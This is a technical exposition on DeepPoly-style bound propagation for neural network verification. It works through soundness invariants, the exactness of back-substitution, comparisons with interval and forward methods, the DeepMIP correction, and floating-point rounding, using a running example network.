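Exactness doesn't remove the unreachable lists that are already in γ(a). In the running example, one such list has x1 to x4 equal to 0, x5 = 1, x6 = 0.5, x7 = 1.5 and x8 = 0.5. It stays because x7 and x8 are the correct sum and difference of x5 and x6.

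The concrete bounds come from back-substitution, so proving the invariant requires showing that back-substitution terminates and gives valid bounds. It terminates because the largest variable index in the expression decreases at each step.

To prove that the numbers are valid, Singh and colleagues show by induction that every intermediate expression b_s satisfies b_s(x) ≤ x_i for every list in γ(a′). The first expression is L_i, for which this is true by the definition of γ. Now suppose it is true for b_s(x) = v′ + Σ w′_j·x_j. Each term falls into one of two cases:

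- If w′_j ≥ 0, then w′_j·x_j ≥ w′_j·L_j(x), because x_j ≥ L_j(x).
- If w′_j < 0, then w′_j·x_j ≥ w′_j·U_j(x), because x_j ≤ U_j(x) and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

Adding the terms gives b_(s+1)(x) ≤ b_s(x) ≤ x_i. Back-substitution ends with the constant l_i, so l_i ≤ x_i. The proof for u_i is the same with the inequalities reversed.

Take the unreachable list above, in which x8 = 0.5. The expressions for the lower bound on x8 have these values:

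| Expression | Value at this list |
|---|---|
| x5 − x6 | 0.5 |
| −0.5·x4 − 1 | −1 |
| −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2 |

The value never rises from one row to the next. It stays the same in the third row because x4 equals x1 − x2 exactly. Kern and colleagues give the proof for whole layers and treat the two kinds of step separately. Replacing an affine layer rewrites the expression without changing its value, so precision is lost only at the activations and at the last step, where the program inserts the bounds on the inputs.

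The proof treats each term separately, so it also covers other versions of back-substitution. Replacing neurons one at a time, in any order, is sound because an unchanged term trivially satisfies the inequality. A program may also stop early and replace each remaining neuron x_j with l_j or u_j, because the invariant guarantees that x_j lies between these bounds. If the program calculates several valid lower bounds, it can keep the largest.

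Full back-substitution uses only the symbolic bounds of earlier neurons, so its proof doesn't need their intervals. The proofs for activations do need the input neuron's interval, so they don't apply if that interval violates the invariant.

### When the invariant fails

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so it is tempting to store 0 as its concrete lower bound in every case. Singh and colleagues warn that this would be incorrect when the lower line is x_j, because it breaks the invariant. A network with one input and two consecutive ReLUs shows the consequences:

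x1 in [−1, 3], x2 ← max(0, x1), x3 ← max(0, x2)

DeepPoly's bounds for x2 are x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.75·x1 + 0.75, with the interval [−1, 3]. Suppose the stored interval were [0, 3] instead. Because the lower bound would then be 0, the transformer for x3 would treat the second ReLU as always active and set both L_3 and U_3 to x2.

At x1 = −0.5, the symbolic lower and upper bounds on x2 are −0.5 and 0.375, so the list x1 = −0.5, x2 = −0.5 belongs to γ(a), although no input produces it and it lies outside the altered box. The second ReLU maps x2 = −0.5 to x3 = 0, so soundness requires γ(a′) to contain the list (−0.5, −0.5, 0). But γ(a′) contains only lists with x3 = x2. The inclusion T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(a′) is therefore false, and the transformer's soundness theorem no longer applies.

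Even so, the analysis loses no value that the network can reach. On every real input, x2 is at least 0 and x3 equals x2, as the new bounds state. More generally, suppose the values computed on some network input satisfy all the symbolic and concrete bounds stored so far. The next transformer's lines are valid for every value in its input's stored interval, so the next value satisfies its own bounds too. Adding the bound x2 ≥ 0 is also sound, because it holds for every ReLU output.

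The altered bound even improves the result. The true value of x3 − x2 is always 0, and with the altered interval the analysis proves this. With the correct interval, the second ReLU counts as unstable, and its upper line is 0.75·x2 + 0.75. Replacing the latest neuron first, the analysis gets:

x3 − x2 ≤ 0.75 − 0.25·x2 ≤ 0.75 − 0.25·x1 ≤ 1

In most networks, an affine layer follows each ReLU layer, so full back-substitution would never use the altered number. If x3 were the affine neuron x3 ← x2, back-substitution would replace x2 with an expression in x1 and return −1, regardless of the interval stored for x2. The altered number affects the analysis only if another activation or a max-pooling neuron uses it directly, or if the program stops back-substitution at that layer.

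If the invariant is broken, the proof can no longer treat each transformer separately, using only membership in γ(a), but the verifier may still prove only true claims.

### Intervals as part of the concretization

The other way to avoid the problem is to include the intervals in γ, as Singh, Sarita and colleagues do in ConstraintFlow:

l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i and L_i(x) ≤ x_i ≤ U_i(x)

Their later paper on the Neuton compiler uses the same definition. *QEBVerif* (2022), which applies DeepPoly to networks with rounded weights, instead defines the concretization by the symbolic bounds alone. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) also keeps the original invariant.

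If γ includes all four bounds, the invariant holds by definition, but soundness is a stronger condition. The proof must show that f(x) lies between l_i and u_i as well as between the two expressions, but it can also use the intervals of earlier neurons directly, because every list in γ(a) satisfies them. ConstraintFlow states the condition in this form for an automated solver, which must prove the four bounds on x_i from the four bounds on the input neurons and x_i = f(x).

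The soundness proofs for the symbolic bounds stay the same. The proofs for the concrete bounds change as follows:

| Transformer | What to prove if γ uses only symbolic bounds | What to prove if γ includes the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLU | the lines stay between l_i and u_i | max(0, x_j) lies between l_i and u_i |
| Sigmoid, tanh | the lines stay between g(l_j) and g(u_j) | g(x_j) lies between g(l_j) and g(u_j) |
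| Max-pooling | x_k ≥ l_i and the upper expression is at most u_i | the maximum lies between l_i and u_i |
| Affine | every value of f on γ(a) lies between l_i and u_i | the same, by the same induction |

For sigmoid and tanh, the proof is now correct as printed. The new obligation concerns the output the function actually produces, so the proof may use x_i = g(x_j). The same reasoning also permits the interval [g(l_j), g(u_j)] alongside Ti-Lin's lines.

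Including the bound x2 ≥ 0 in the definition also removes the ReLU counterexample. The list (−0.5, −0.5) no longer belongs to γ(a), so the second transformer doesn't have to account for it. A ReLU with lower line x_j may then store a concrete lower bound of 0. The version of DeepPoly that Singh, Sarita and colleagues wrote in ConstraintFlow instead always sets the lower expression of an unstable ReLU to 0, so the concrete bound 0 satisfies the original invariant too.

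A third requirement is weaker than both. Zhong and colleagues say only that the interval must include every value the neuron can possibly take. Singh and colleagues describe the invariant in similar words in the overview of their paper, before they formalize it as a condition on γ. The three requirements differ on which intervals a program may store:

| Stored interval | Contains everything the symbolic bounds allow | Sound when γ includes the intervals | Contains every value the network reaches |
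|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] for a ReLU on [−1, 3] with lower line x_j | no | yes | yes |
| [0.269, 0.731] for sigmoid on [−1, 1] with Ti-Lin's upper line | no | yes | yes |
| [0, 2] for x7 in the running example | no | no | yes |

In the last row, 2 is the true maximum of x7, which a program might get from an exact solver. The values x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = x4 = 1, x5 = x6 = 1.5 satisfy every symbolic and concrete bound on the first six neurons, yet they give x7 = 3. Adding the intervals to γ does not exclude these values, so the affine transformer cannot justify the bound of 2. The bound is still safe to use because the argument about reachable values holds for any true bound, but the solver has to supply the proof that this one is true.

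## When back-substitution is tighter, and when it is not

On the running example, back-substitution gives 5.5 as the upper bound for x11, while interval analysis gives 7. A third method, forward symbolic substitution, rewrites each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs as soon as it reaches the neuron, and later layers reuse those bounds. It produces the following bounds from the same ReLU lines:

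| Neuron | Lower bound | Upper bound | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7, x9 | 0 | x1 + 2 | [0, 3] |
| x8 | −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | [−2, 2] |
| x10, x12 | 0 | 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | 1 | 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 4.5 | [1, 6] |
| x13 | −0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2 − 0.5 | 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 4.5 | [−1, 6] |

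Forward substitution needs only one pass through the network, but every neuron's bounds can mention every input. The next table compares the three methods with the true values:

| Method | x7, upper | x11, upper | x13, lower | x13, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval substitution | 4 | 7 | −1 | 7 |
| Forward symbolic substitution | 3 | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| Back-substitution | 3 | 5.5 | 1 | 4 |
| True value | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

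Only back-substitution proves the property, which requires a positive lower bound for x13.

### Where forward substitution loses precision

The two symbolic methods agree up to x10. They differ at x11 because x6 affects it through both x7 and x8, with coefficients 1 and −0.5. Back-substitution adds these before it replaces x6, so x6 contributes:

0.5·U_6

Forward substitution has already replaced x6 in both places. The upper bound on x7 uses U_6, and the upper bound on x8 uses L_6, so x6 contributes:

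U_6 − 0.5·L_6

This uses the upper bound U_6 for x6 when computing x7 and the lower bound L_6 when computing x8, although x6 has only one value. The excess is 0.5·(U_6 − L_6), or 0.25·x4 + 0.5. At the input (1, 1), where both upper bounds on x11 are largest, x4 is 0 and the excess is 0.5, which accounts for the whole difference between 6 and 5.5.

For x13, the neuron that matters is x10, which forward substitution replaces too early for it to cancel in x11 − x12.

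The same calculation works for any neuron. Suppose a neuron reaches an expression along several routes, with positive coefficients that add up to P and negative ones that add up to −N. Relaxing the neuron separately on each route makes the bound looser by:

min(P, N)·(U − L)

No precision is lost if all the coefficients have the same sign or if the neuron's two symbolic bounds are equal. The loss is largest when the coefficients from different routes nearly cancel, as they do for x10.

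### Back-substitution is exact over γ

Back-substitution finds the tightest bounds that the symbolic constraints allow, provided it always replaces the latest neuron first. The lower and upper bounds it returns for a linear expression are then the exact minimum and maximum of that expression over γ, the set of neuron values that satisfy the constraints.

To prove this for the minimum, take an expression e = v + w_1·x_1 + … + w_k·x_k, and let γ_k be the concretization for the first k neurons. Pick any list x′ of earlier values in γ_(k−1). The constraints allow x_k to take any value from L_k(x′) to U_k(x′). If w_k is positive or zero, e is smallest at x_k = L_k(x′). If w_k is negative, e is smallest at x_k = U_k(x′). Let e′ be the expression after this replacement. Then:

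minimum of e over γ_k = minimum of e′ over γ_(k−1)

The replacement is one step of back-substitution. Repeating it removes all the neurons, including the inputs, and leaves a constant. Since no step changes the minimum, the constant is the minimum of e over γ_k. The same argument with L and U swapped proves the claim for the maximum.

The proof relies on three conditions:

- Each neuron has one constraint on each side. With two lower constraints, the smallest allowed value of x_k would be the larger of two expressions, which is not linear.
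- The latest neuron goes first, or the latest layer in a strictly layered network. Otherwise a later replacement could reintroduce a neuron that has already gone, as happened with x9 − x7 in the printed formula.
- Every list in γ_(k−1) extends to a list in γ_k, which means that L_k(x′) ≤ U_k(x′).

The third condition relies on the domain invariant. For an affine neuron, the condition holds because the two expressions are equal. For an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u], the upper line is −λ·l above the lower line at the left end and (1 − λ)·u above it at the right end. Neither gap is negative, so the upper line does not fall below the lower line inside the interval, but it can outside. For x5, the upper line 0.5·x3 + 1 falls below the lower line 0 when x3 is less than −2. If γ contained a list with x3 = −3, no value of x5 would satisfy both constraints. The list would drop out of γ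 at the next step, but back-substitution would still count it, and the result could be looser than the true minimum. The invariant rules this out because it keeps x3 in [−2, 2] for every list in γ.

The proof also shows how to find a list that reaches the bound. For the upper bound on x11, the final expression is x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, so both inputs should be 1. Setting each later neuron to whichever symbolic bound the substitution used gives:

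| | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 | x9 | x10 | x11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List in γ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Network on (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first list satisfies every symbolic constraint, so no valid argument from these constraints alone can give an upper bound below 5.5. The same limit holds for forward substitution, depth-first substitution and block summaries if they use the same lines. In practice, a forward method may find wider intervals for some ReLU inputs and so choose different lines, in which case this guarantee no longer applies.

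The bounds are exact for one expression at a time. Over γ, the minimum of x11 is exactly 1 and the maximum of x12 is exactly 2, but no single list in γ attains both, so x13 needs its own back-substitution.

### Why going further back helps

Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* that back-substitution can give tighter bounds because the resulting expression may be evaluated over a more exact domain. Stopping early can seem better because each replacement of a ReLU by a line gives an expression at least as loose as the previous one.

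A replacement can loosen the expression for the values the network really computes, but the exactness proof shows that it leaves the maximum over γ unchanged. For x11, every expression from x9 + x10 + 1 to x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 has a maximum of 5.5 over γ. Stopping early gives 6 because inserting separate intervals for x7 and x8, or for x5 and x6, ignores the relations between them. The input region is a box, so there are no such relations between the inputs.

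Full back-substitution is therefore never looser than stopping early, provided the stored intervals contain γ. The bound can loosen for a few layers along the way, as the upper bound on x13 did when it went from 4 to 5, but it always tightens again by the end. Keeping the tightest bound from all the layers, as GPUPoly does, can therefore improve the final bound only if some stored intervals contain information that the symbolic constraints lack.

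### Why some papers call the result approximate

Ryou and colleagues describe back-substitution as optimizing a linear expression within the region that DeepPoly's constraints define, which agrees with the proof above. Other descriptions are more cautious. Salman and colleagues say that methods like DeepPoly and CROWN solve an optimization problem "greedily", and Singh, Sarita and colleagues call the result an approximate solution to a linear program.

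Salman and colleagues write the problem for a whole network. Let z be the inputs of an activation layer and x⁺ its outputs. With one line on each side, the task is to minimize a linear function of the last layer subject to these constraints at every layer:

- z = W·x + b, where x is the output of the previous layer
- a·z + d ≤ x⁺ ≤ A·z + D, where a, A, d and D give the slopes and constants of the lines
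- l ≤ z ≤ u

Back-substitution is the greedy method, which assumes the worst case for each neuron separately. It uses the third group of constraints only to choose the lines beforehand, so its result is in general only a lower bound on the optimum.

With DeepPoly's own intervals, however, the domain invariant guarantees that the symbolic constraints already imply the third group. Removing that group does not change the optimum, so the greedy method finds the exact optimum.

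A difference appears when a program takes intervals from another source. Suppose an exact solver has proved that x7 is at most 2. Full back-substitution ignores this and still returns 5.5 for x11. A linear-programming solver can use it. In terms of x5 and x6, the upper bound on x11 is:

1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 = x5 + 0.5·(x5 + x6) + 2

Since x5 and x7 = x5 + x6 are both at most 2, the expression is at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the true maximum. Stopping back-substitution at x7 and x8 also gives 5, because x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 ≤ 2 + 1 + 2. Keeping the best bound from every layer does help in this case.

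The optimum can also improve if the problem contains more than one lower constraint per ReLU. Salman and colleagues' general formulation allows any convex lower bound, including max(0, z), which combines the two lower lines of a ReLU. Take the expression x5 − 0.5·x3, which is never negative:

| Lower constraint on x5 | Expression after replacing x5 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| x5 ≥ 0 | −0.5·x3 | −1 |
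| x5 ≥ x3 | 0.5·x3 | −1 |
| both | max(0, x3) − 0.5·x3 | 0 |
| x5 ≥ 0.5·x3 | 0 | 0 |

DeepPoly's two candidate lines together prove the bound of 0, but neither does alone. The last row shows that a single line with an intermediate slope also proves it for this expression. Verifiers such as α-CROWN search for such slopes, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the search runs separately for the lower and the upper bound.

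Singh, Sarita and colleagues refer to the linear program over the DeepPoly constraints. Their version of DeepPoly includes the intervals in γ, but these are redundant too, because it always uses 0 as the lower line and computes the intervals by back-substitution. In a layered network, this version's answer is exact for that linear program. The word "approximate" fits other programs their language can describe, such as those that substitute depth-first or stop before the inputs.

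### When plain intervals are tighter

The exactness result compares methods that use the same constraints. Interval analysis uses different constraints, in which every line is flat, and a flat line can give a tighter bound than a sloped one.

The simplest example is a single ReLU, y = max(0, t), with t in [−1, 3]. DeepPoly uses t as the lower bound on y, which gives y the interval [−1, 3], while interval analysis gives [0, 3].

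The usual ranking, in which DeepPoly is tighter than interval analysis, therefore does not hold for every neuron. Salman and colleagues treat interval analysis as the case where the greedy method looks back only one layer, and describe its bounds as looser. Its bounds are generally looser in experiments too. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) cites measurements that rank interval analysis as the loosest of four methods and DeepPoly as the tightest.

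A program can fix the example by running interval analysis alongside DeepPoly and intersecting the two results, as long as the concretization includes the intervals. Later back-substitutions still use the line t, and the 0 helps only if they stop at y.

Intersection also doesn't help when both methods fail for different reasons. Add a second input r in [0, 1] and two affine neurons, p = r and q = r. The expression y + p − q always equals y, so it is never negative:

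| Method | Calculation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Back-substitution, lower line t | t + r − r | −1 |
| Back-substitution, lower line 0 | 0 + r − r | 0 |

Of the two facts y ≥ 0 and p = q, interval analysis captures only the first and DeepPoly only the second. Intersecting their bounds still gives −1.

The flat lower line solves both problems here. More generally, if every unstable ReLU in a ReLU network uses slope 0, DeepPoly's intervals are never wider than those of interval analysis. The proof is by induction over the neurons. At an affine neuron, back-substitution finds the exact range over γ, which lies inside the box that interval analysis uses, so the range cannot be wider. DeepPoly gives an unstable ReLU the interval [0, u], while interval analysis gives it a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of at least u. DeepPoly represents a stable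 ReLU exactly. All the unstable ReLUs in the running example use slope 0, so interval analysis cannot give tighter bounds there.

But always choosing 0 as the lower bound for y can give looser results. For t in [−1, 3], the difference y − t is never negative. The lower bound y ≥ t proves this, because it gives y − t ≥ t − t = 0, whereas y ≥ 0 gives only y − t ≥ −t ≥ −3. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies the two fixed choices as separate methods, DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1.

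### A smaller region can give a looser bound

Shrinking the input region removes inputs, so it can only raise the true minimum of an expression. DeepPoly's lower bound can nevertheless fall. Take y = max(0, t) again and move the lower end of the interval towards zero:

| Interval for t | Slope of the lower line | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, 2] | 0 | 0 |
| [−2, 2] | 0 | 0 |
| [−1.9, 2] | 1 | −1.9 |
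| [−1, 2] | 1 | −1 |
| [0, 2] | stable, y = t | 0 |

The slope changes from 0 to 1 when the positive part of the interval becomes longer than the negative part. The bound then drops suddenly and recovers only gradually as the interval shrinks.

Interval methods are usually inclusion isotonic, which means that shrinking the input region never widens the output interval. An appendix of *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) shows that CROWN lacks this property, using a ReLU whose upper line is 0.4·t + 1.2, the line for the first interval in the table, [−3, 2]. The same appendix constructs a substitute that has the property, the CROWN Interval Extension. Its intervals contain those of both CROWN and interval analysis, so it is never tighter than either, but it is useful for theory. The width of its intervals is at most a constant times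 the width of the input region, so CROWN's intervals must also shrink to a point as the region does, even if they sometimes widen on the way.

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) seems to contradict this by claiming that a smaller input interval gives tighter relaxation bounds. The claim is false for DeepPoly's adaptive rule, as the table shows, but true for ReLU networks if each neuron's lower slope λ is fixed in advance.

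To see why, suppose the smaller region gives a ReLU's input an interval inside the old one. If the ReLU is still unstable, its upper line joins the endpoints of its graph over the new interval. Because the ReLU is convex, this line lies on or below the old one there. The lower line is unchanged. If the ReLU has become stable, its bounds are exact, so they can't be looser than the old ones. The new γ therefore lies inside the old γ. Since back-substitution finds the exact minimum and maximum over γ, the next interval also lies inside the old one, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

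Non-monotonicity matters for verifiers that split a region when the first attempt fails. Splitting [−3, 2] at −1 gives a lower bound of 0 on the left part and −1 on the right part, and the −1 is worse than the bound of 0 for the whole region. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the old bound, which also holds for each part.

The slope flip also means that better intermediate intervals can lead to a worse final bound. CROWN-IBP is a faster method that uses interval analysis for the inputs of the ReLUs and back-substitution only for the network's output. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* notes that it is neither strictly more nor strictly less precise than DeepPoly, though in practice its precision falls between those of interval analysis and DeepPoly. Extending the running example by one neuron, y = max(0, 1.8 − x7), gives a case where it wins:

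| Method | Range of x7 | Range of 1.8 − x7 | Lower slope | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | [0, 3] | [−1.2, 1.8] | 1 | −1.2 |
| CROWN-IBP | [0, 4] | [−2.2, 1.8] | 0 | 0 |

DeepPoly has the better interval for x7, but this interval makes the area rule choose the worse line for the question at hand.

The jumps make certified training harder. This kind of training adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more about it, and it works best if the bounds change smoothly with the weights. According to the 2024 paper on loss smoothing, DeepPoly's slope rule can turn a small change in the input bounds into a large change in the output bounds. In experiments for *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), CROWN had more discontinuities than a variant of CROWN-IBP. Separately, the 2021 paper rates CROWN as highly sensitive because the slope of the upper line, u/(u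 − l), depends on the bounds, as it also does in the zonotope method DeepZ.

### The error that remains

Back-substitution gives x7 an upper bound of 3, although x7 never exceeds 2. Back-substitution is exact over γ, so the gap comes from the ReLU relaxations, and a better order of substitution cannot close it.

For an input in [−2, 2], the upper line 0.5·x3 + 1 lies above the ReLU by 1 − 0.5·|x3|. This is zero at both ends, so the line is as low as it can be for x5 alone, and the same is true for x6. For the sum x7 = x5 + x6, the bound is x1 + 2, and the two gaps add up to:

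2 − 0.5·(|x3| + |x4|) = 2 − max(|x1|, |x2|)

The last step holds because |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is always twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Neither input exceeds 1 in size, so the gap is at least 1 everywhere:

| Input (x1, x2) | Gap for x5 | Gap for x6 | x7 | Bound x1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
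| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each line touches its ReLU somewhere in the region, but the lines never touch their ReLUs at the same input. The bound x7 ≤ x1 + 1 is therefore also valid and gives the true maximum of 2. The symbolic constraints do not imply this bound, because they describe x5 and x6 separately.

Zelazny and colleagues use this function as their main example. They call a bound like x1 + 2 detached because it never touches the function in the region. Detached bounds arise whenever back-substitution adds the linear bounds of several ReLUs and those bounds are exact at different inputs. The gap can grow with every layer.

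Their correction, DeepMIP, measures the detachment and subtracts it. Let g be the expression before a layer of ReLUs is replaced, let h be the expression after the replacement, and let E = h − g be the error. For an upper bound, E is never negative, and:

maximum of g ≤ maximum of h − minimum of E

Ordinary back-substitution uses only the fact that the minimum of E is at least 0. DeepMIP calculates that minimum with a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, which can handle the two cases of each ReLU exactly. This is much easier than solving the whole network exactly, because E involves only one layer of ReLUs at a time.

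On the running example, the correction closes the gap for x11 completely:

1. Replacing x10 with 0.5·x8 + 1 causes an error of 1 − 0.5·|x8|. Its minimum is 0, at x8 = 2 or x8 = −2, so there is nothing to subtract.
2. The expression is now 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2. Replacing x5 and x6 causes an error of 2 − 0.75·|x3| − 0.25·|x4|. Since |x3| + |x4| is at most 2, the error is smallest at |x3| = 2 and x4 = 0, where it is 0.5.
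3. Subtracting 0.5 from the old bound of 5.5 gives 5, the true maximum.

At the first layer of ReLUs, DeepMIP can skip the subtraction and have the solver maximize 1.5·max(0, x3) + 0.5·max(0, x4) + 2 directly. This bound is never looser than the one from subtraction, and it can be tighter because the maximum of h and the minimum of E may occur at different inputs. Here both methods give 5. In Zelazny and colleagues' own example, a network with three inputs, the correction lowers the output's upper bound from 6.6 to 6, which they identify in their slides as the optimum.

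The number of MIP problems for each neuron grows with its depth, so Zelazny and colleagues also tested MiniMIP, a version that needs less computation. It solves only the last problem, where the expression is a sum of first-layer ReLUs, and uses ordinary back-substitution for everything after that layer. On the running example, this still gives 5, because the other correction was 0.

They compared MiniMIP with their own implementation of α-CROWN and with PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes several neurons jointly. The test covered four fully connected MNIST networks and the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images, 3,829 cases in total. The table gives the number of cases each method proved robust, with the average time per case in parentheses:

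| Hidden layers, total neurons | Perturbation | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 510 | 0.026 | 207 (38 s) | 504 (123 s) | 581 (302 s) |
| 8 layers, 810 | 0.026 | 223 (88 s) | 427 (252 s) | 463 (452 s) |
| 5 layers, 1,010 | 0.015 | 349 (93 s) | 652 (222 s) | 709 (801 s) |
| 8 layers, 1,610 | 0.015 | 308 (257 s) | 600 (462 s) | 625 (1,121 s) |
| Total proved | | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

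The comparison with α-CROWN is the most informative, because MiniMIP is the same implementation with the correction added. The correction more than doubled the number of proofs, from 28% of the cases to 62%, even though α-CROWN already optimizes its slopes. Better lower lines alone evidently leave much of the error. MiniMIP's advantage over PRIMA is much smaller, at 195 cases according to the paper's table (198 in its text), and it narrows from 77 cases on the smallest network to 25 on the largest.

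MiniMIP's extra proofs took more time. It ran for about 5.6 times as long as α-CROWN and 2.5 times as long as PRIMA, and it reached the two-hour limit in two cases. All the experiments ran on CPUs, with networks of at most 1,610 neurons. Zelazny and colleagues suggest trying faster methods first and using the correction only for the cases those methods fail to prove.

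## Soundness of the running program: rounding errors and machine-checked rules

The soundness proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. Singh and colleagues point out that DeepPoly's rules become unsound in floating-point arithmetic unless the program accounts for the rounding errors. Mistakes in the rules can also make a verifier unsound, and researchers now use automated solvers to look for them.

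### How rounding breaks a bound

Rounding up the coefficients of an upper bound can make the bound unsound. For a ReLU r = max(0, t) with t in [−2, 1], the upper line is t/3 + 2/3. If the computer keeps two decimals and rounds both fractions up, the line becomes 0.34·t + 0.67. At t = −2 this line has height −0.01, which is below the ReLU's output of 0, because rounding the slope up lowers the line where t is negative.

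Rounding the slope down and the constant up works for t in [−2, 1], since the rounded line, 0.33·t + 0.67, is 0.01 at t = −2 and 1 at t = 1. It fails for t in [−1, 2], where the exact line is 2/3·t + 2/3. The rounded line, 0.66·t + 0.67, is only 1.99 at t = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2. So no single rounding direction for the slope is always safe.

Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so individual errors are far smaller. But a robustness proof depends only on the sign of the final lower bound. If the true minimum is slightly negative, a tiny error can make the computed bound positive and produce a false proof. Singh and colleagues note that Fast-Lin and the exact method of Katz and colleagues are both unsound under floating-point rounding, and that making Fast-Lin sound would not be trivial.

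### Intervals as coefficients

DeepPoly's remedy is to store an interval for each coefficient and constant instead of a single number. The program rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the exact value always lies inside. In two decimals, the upper bound on r becomes:

[0.33, 0.34]·t + [0.66, 0.67]

For a given t, this expression is an interval, and its largest value is the upper bound. That value is −0.66 + 0.67 = 0.01 at t = −2 and 0.34 + 0.67 = 1.01 at t = 1, both above the ReLU's values of 0 and 1. A lower bound uses the smallest value instead. The ReLU's lower line needs no rounding because its slope is 0 or 1.

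The concretization also changes to contain lists of floating-point numbers in which each x_i lies between the smallest value of L_i and the largest value of U_i.

The concrete bounds for r stay at [0, 1], although the rounded upper expression allows r = 1.01 at t = 1. This breaks the domain invariant as literally stated, because γ is no longer inside the box. The stored interval still contains every value the ReLU can output, since max(0, t) involves no rounding and t never exceeds 1.

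### A third case in back-substitution

Back-substitution replaces a neuron with its lower or upper expression, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. If the coefficient is an interval that contains zero, the sign is unknown. Singh and colleagues add a third case, in which the program uses the neuron's concrete bounds.

Suppose a later neuron computes y = 3r − t. In exact arithmetic, replacing r by its upper line gives 3·(t/3 + 2/3) − t = 2. The terms in t cancel, and 2 is the true maximum of y. With rounded coefficients, the same step gives:

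[0.99, 1.02]·t + [1.98, 2.01] − t = [−0.01, 0.02]·t + [1.98, 2.01]

The exact coefficient of t is 0, but the program has only the interval [−0.01, 0.02] for it. To bound y from above, the program would replace t with its upper expression if the coefficient were positive and with its lower expression if it were negative. Since the interval includes both signs, the program instead multiplies it by t's concrete interval, [−2, 1]. The four products of the endpoints are 0.02, −0.01, −0.04 and 0.02. For an upper bound, the program adds the largest product to the upper end of the constant, which gives y ≤ 2.01 + 0.02 = 2.03. For a lower bound, it would add the smallest product to the lower end of the constant.

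The substitution for t ends here, so the analysis loses any relation between t and earlier neurons. This usually loosens the bound only slightly because the coefficient is close to zero. The bound loosens more if t has a wide interval or if the same thing happens to many neurons.

### Sigmoid lines that cross the curve

When a sigmoid's input is never positive, DeepPoly uses the chord between the two ends of the curve as the upper line. If the program starts at the left end and rounds the slope down, the line falls below the curve before it reaches the right end.

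Consider sigmoid on [−1, −0.99], with four decimals for the function values:

- σ(−1) lies in [0.2689, 0.2690].
- σ(−0.99) lies in [0.2709, 0.2710].
- The difference lies in [0.0019, 0.0021], so the slope lies in [0.19, 0.21].

The true slope is about 0.197. A line that starts at 0.2689 with slope 0.19 reaches 0.2708 at the right end, where the curve is above 0.2709.

Singh and colleagues report that this happens frequently for small perturbations. Subtracting two nearly equal values leaves few correct digits, and dividing by the width of a narrow interval magnifies the error. On [−2, −1], the same rounding would place the slope in [0.1496, 0.1498].

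If the program detects a crossing, it returns a box, in which both symbolic bounds are constants (here they would be 0.2689 and 0.2710). The box discards the relation between input and output, but on such a narrow interval it is only 0.0021 high.

Singh and colleagues state all these modified rules without a separate proof.

### The idealized network and the deployed network

Rounding occurs in both the verifier's calculations and the network's. A verifier that is sound for an idealized network, which computes with exact real numbers, can still be wrong about the deployed network.

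To see how, take two inputs fixed at p = 16,777,216 and q = 1, and a network that computes:

a = p + q, b = p, y = a − b

The exact value of y is 1. Single-precision arithmetic, which many deployed networks use, cannot represent 16,777,217, so it rounds a to 16,777,216 and the network outputs y = 0.

Back-substitution turns a − b into (p + q) − p, which simplifies to q. Every coefficient is a small whole number, so nothing needs rounding, and the analysis returns 1 as both the lower and upper bound. It would therefore prove that y is at least 0.5, which holds for the idealized network but not for the deployed one.

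The printed floating-point rules have this problem if the program simply adds coefficients, as in the example. Their concretization allows a = 16,777,216, and therefore y = 0, but the substitution excludes that possibility. By themselves, interval coefficients account for rounding in the verifier's arithmetic but not in the network's sums.

A program can account for both by widening the constant of each affine neuron. Let δ be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. If a network adds up n products w_j·x_j, and no value becomes too large or too close to zero for the number format, the total error is at most about:

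n·δ·Σ |w_j·x_j|

This holds for any order of addition. In the example, the single addition in a can be off by about 1, so the widened analysis would put y between roughly 0 and 2. That range includes the deployed output, but it no longer proves that y is at least 0.5.

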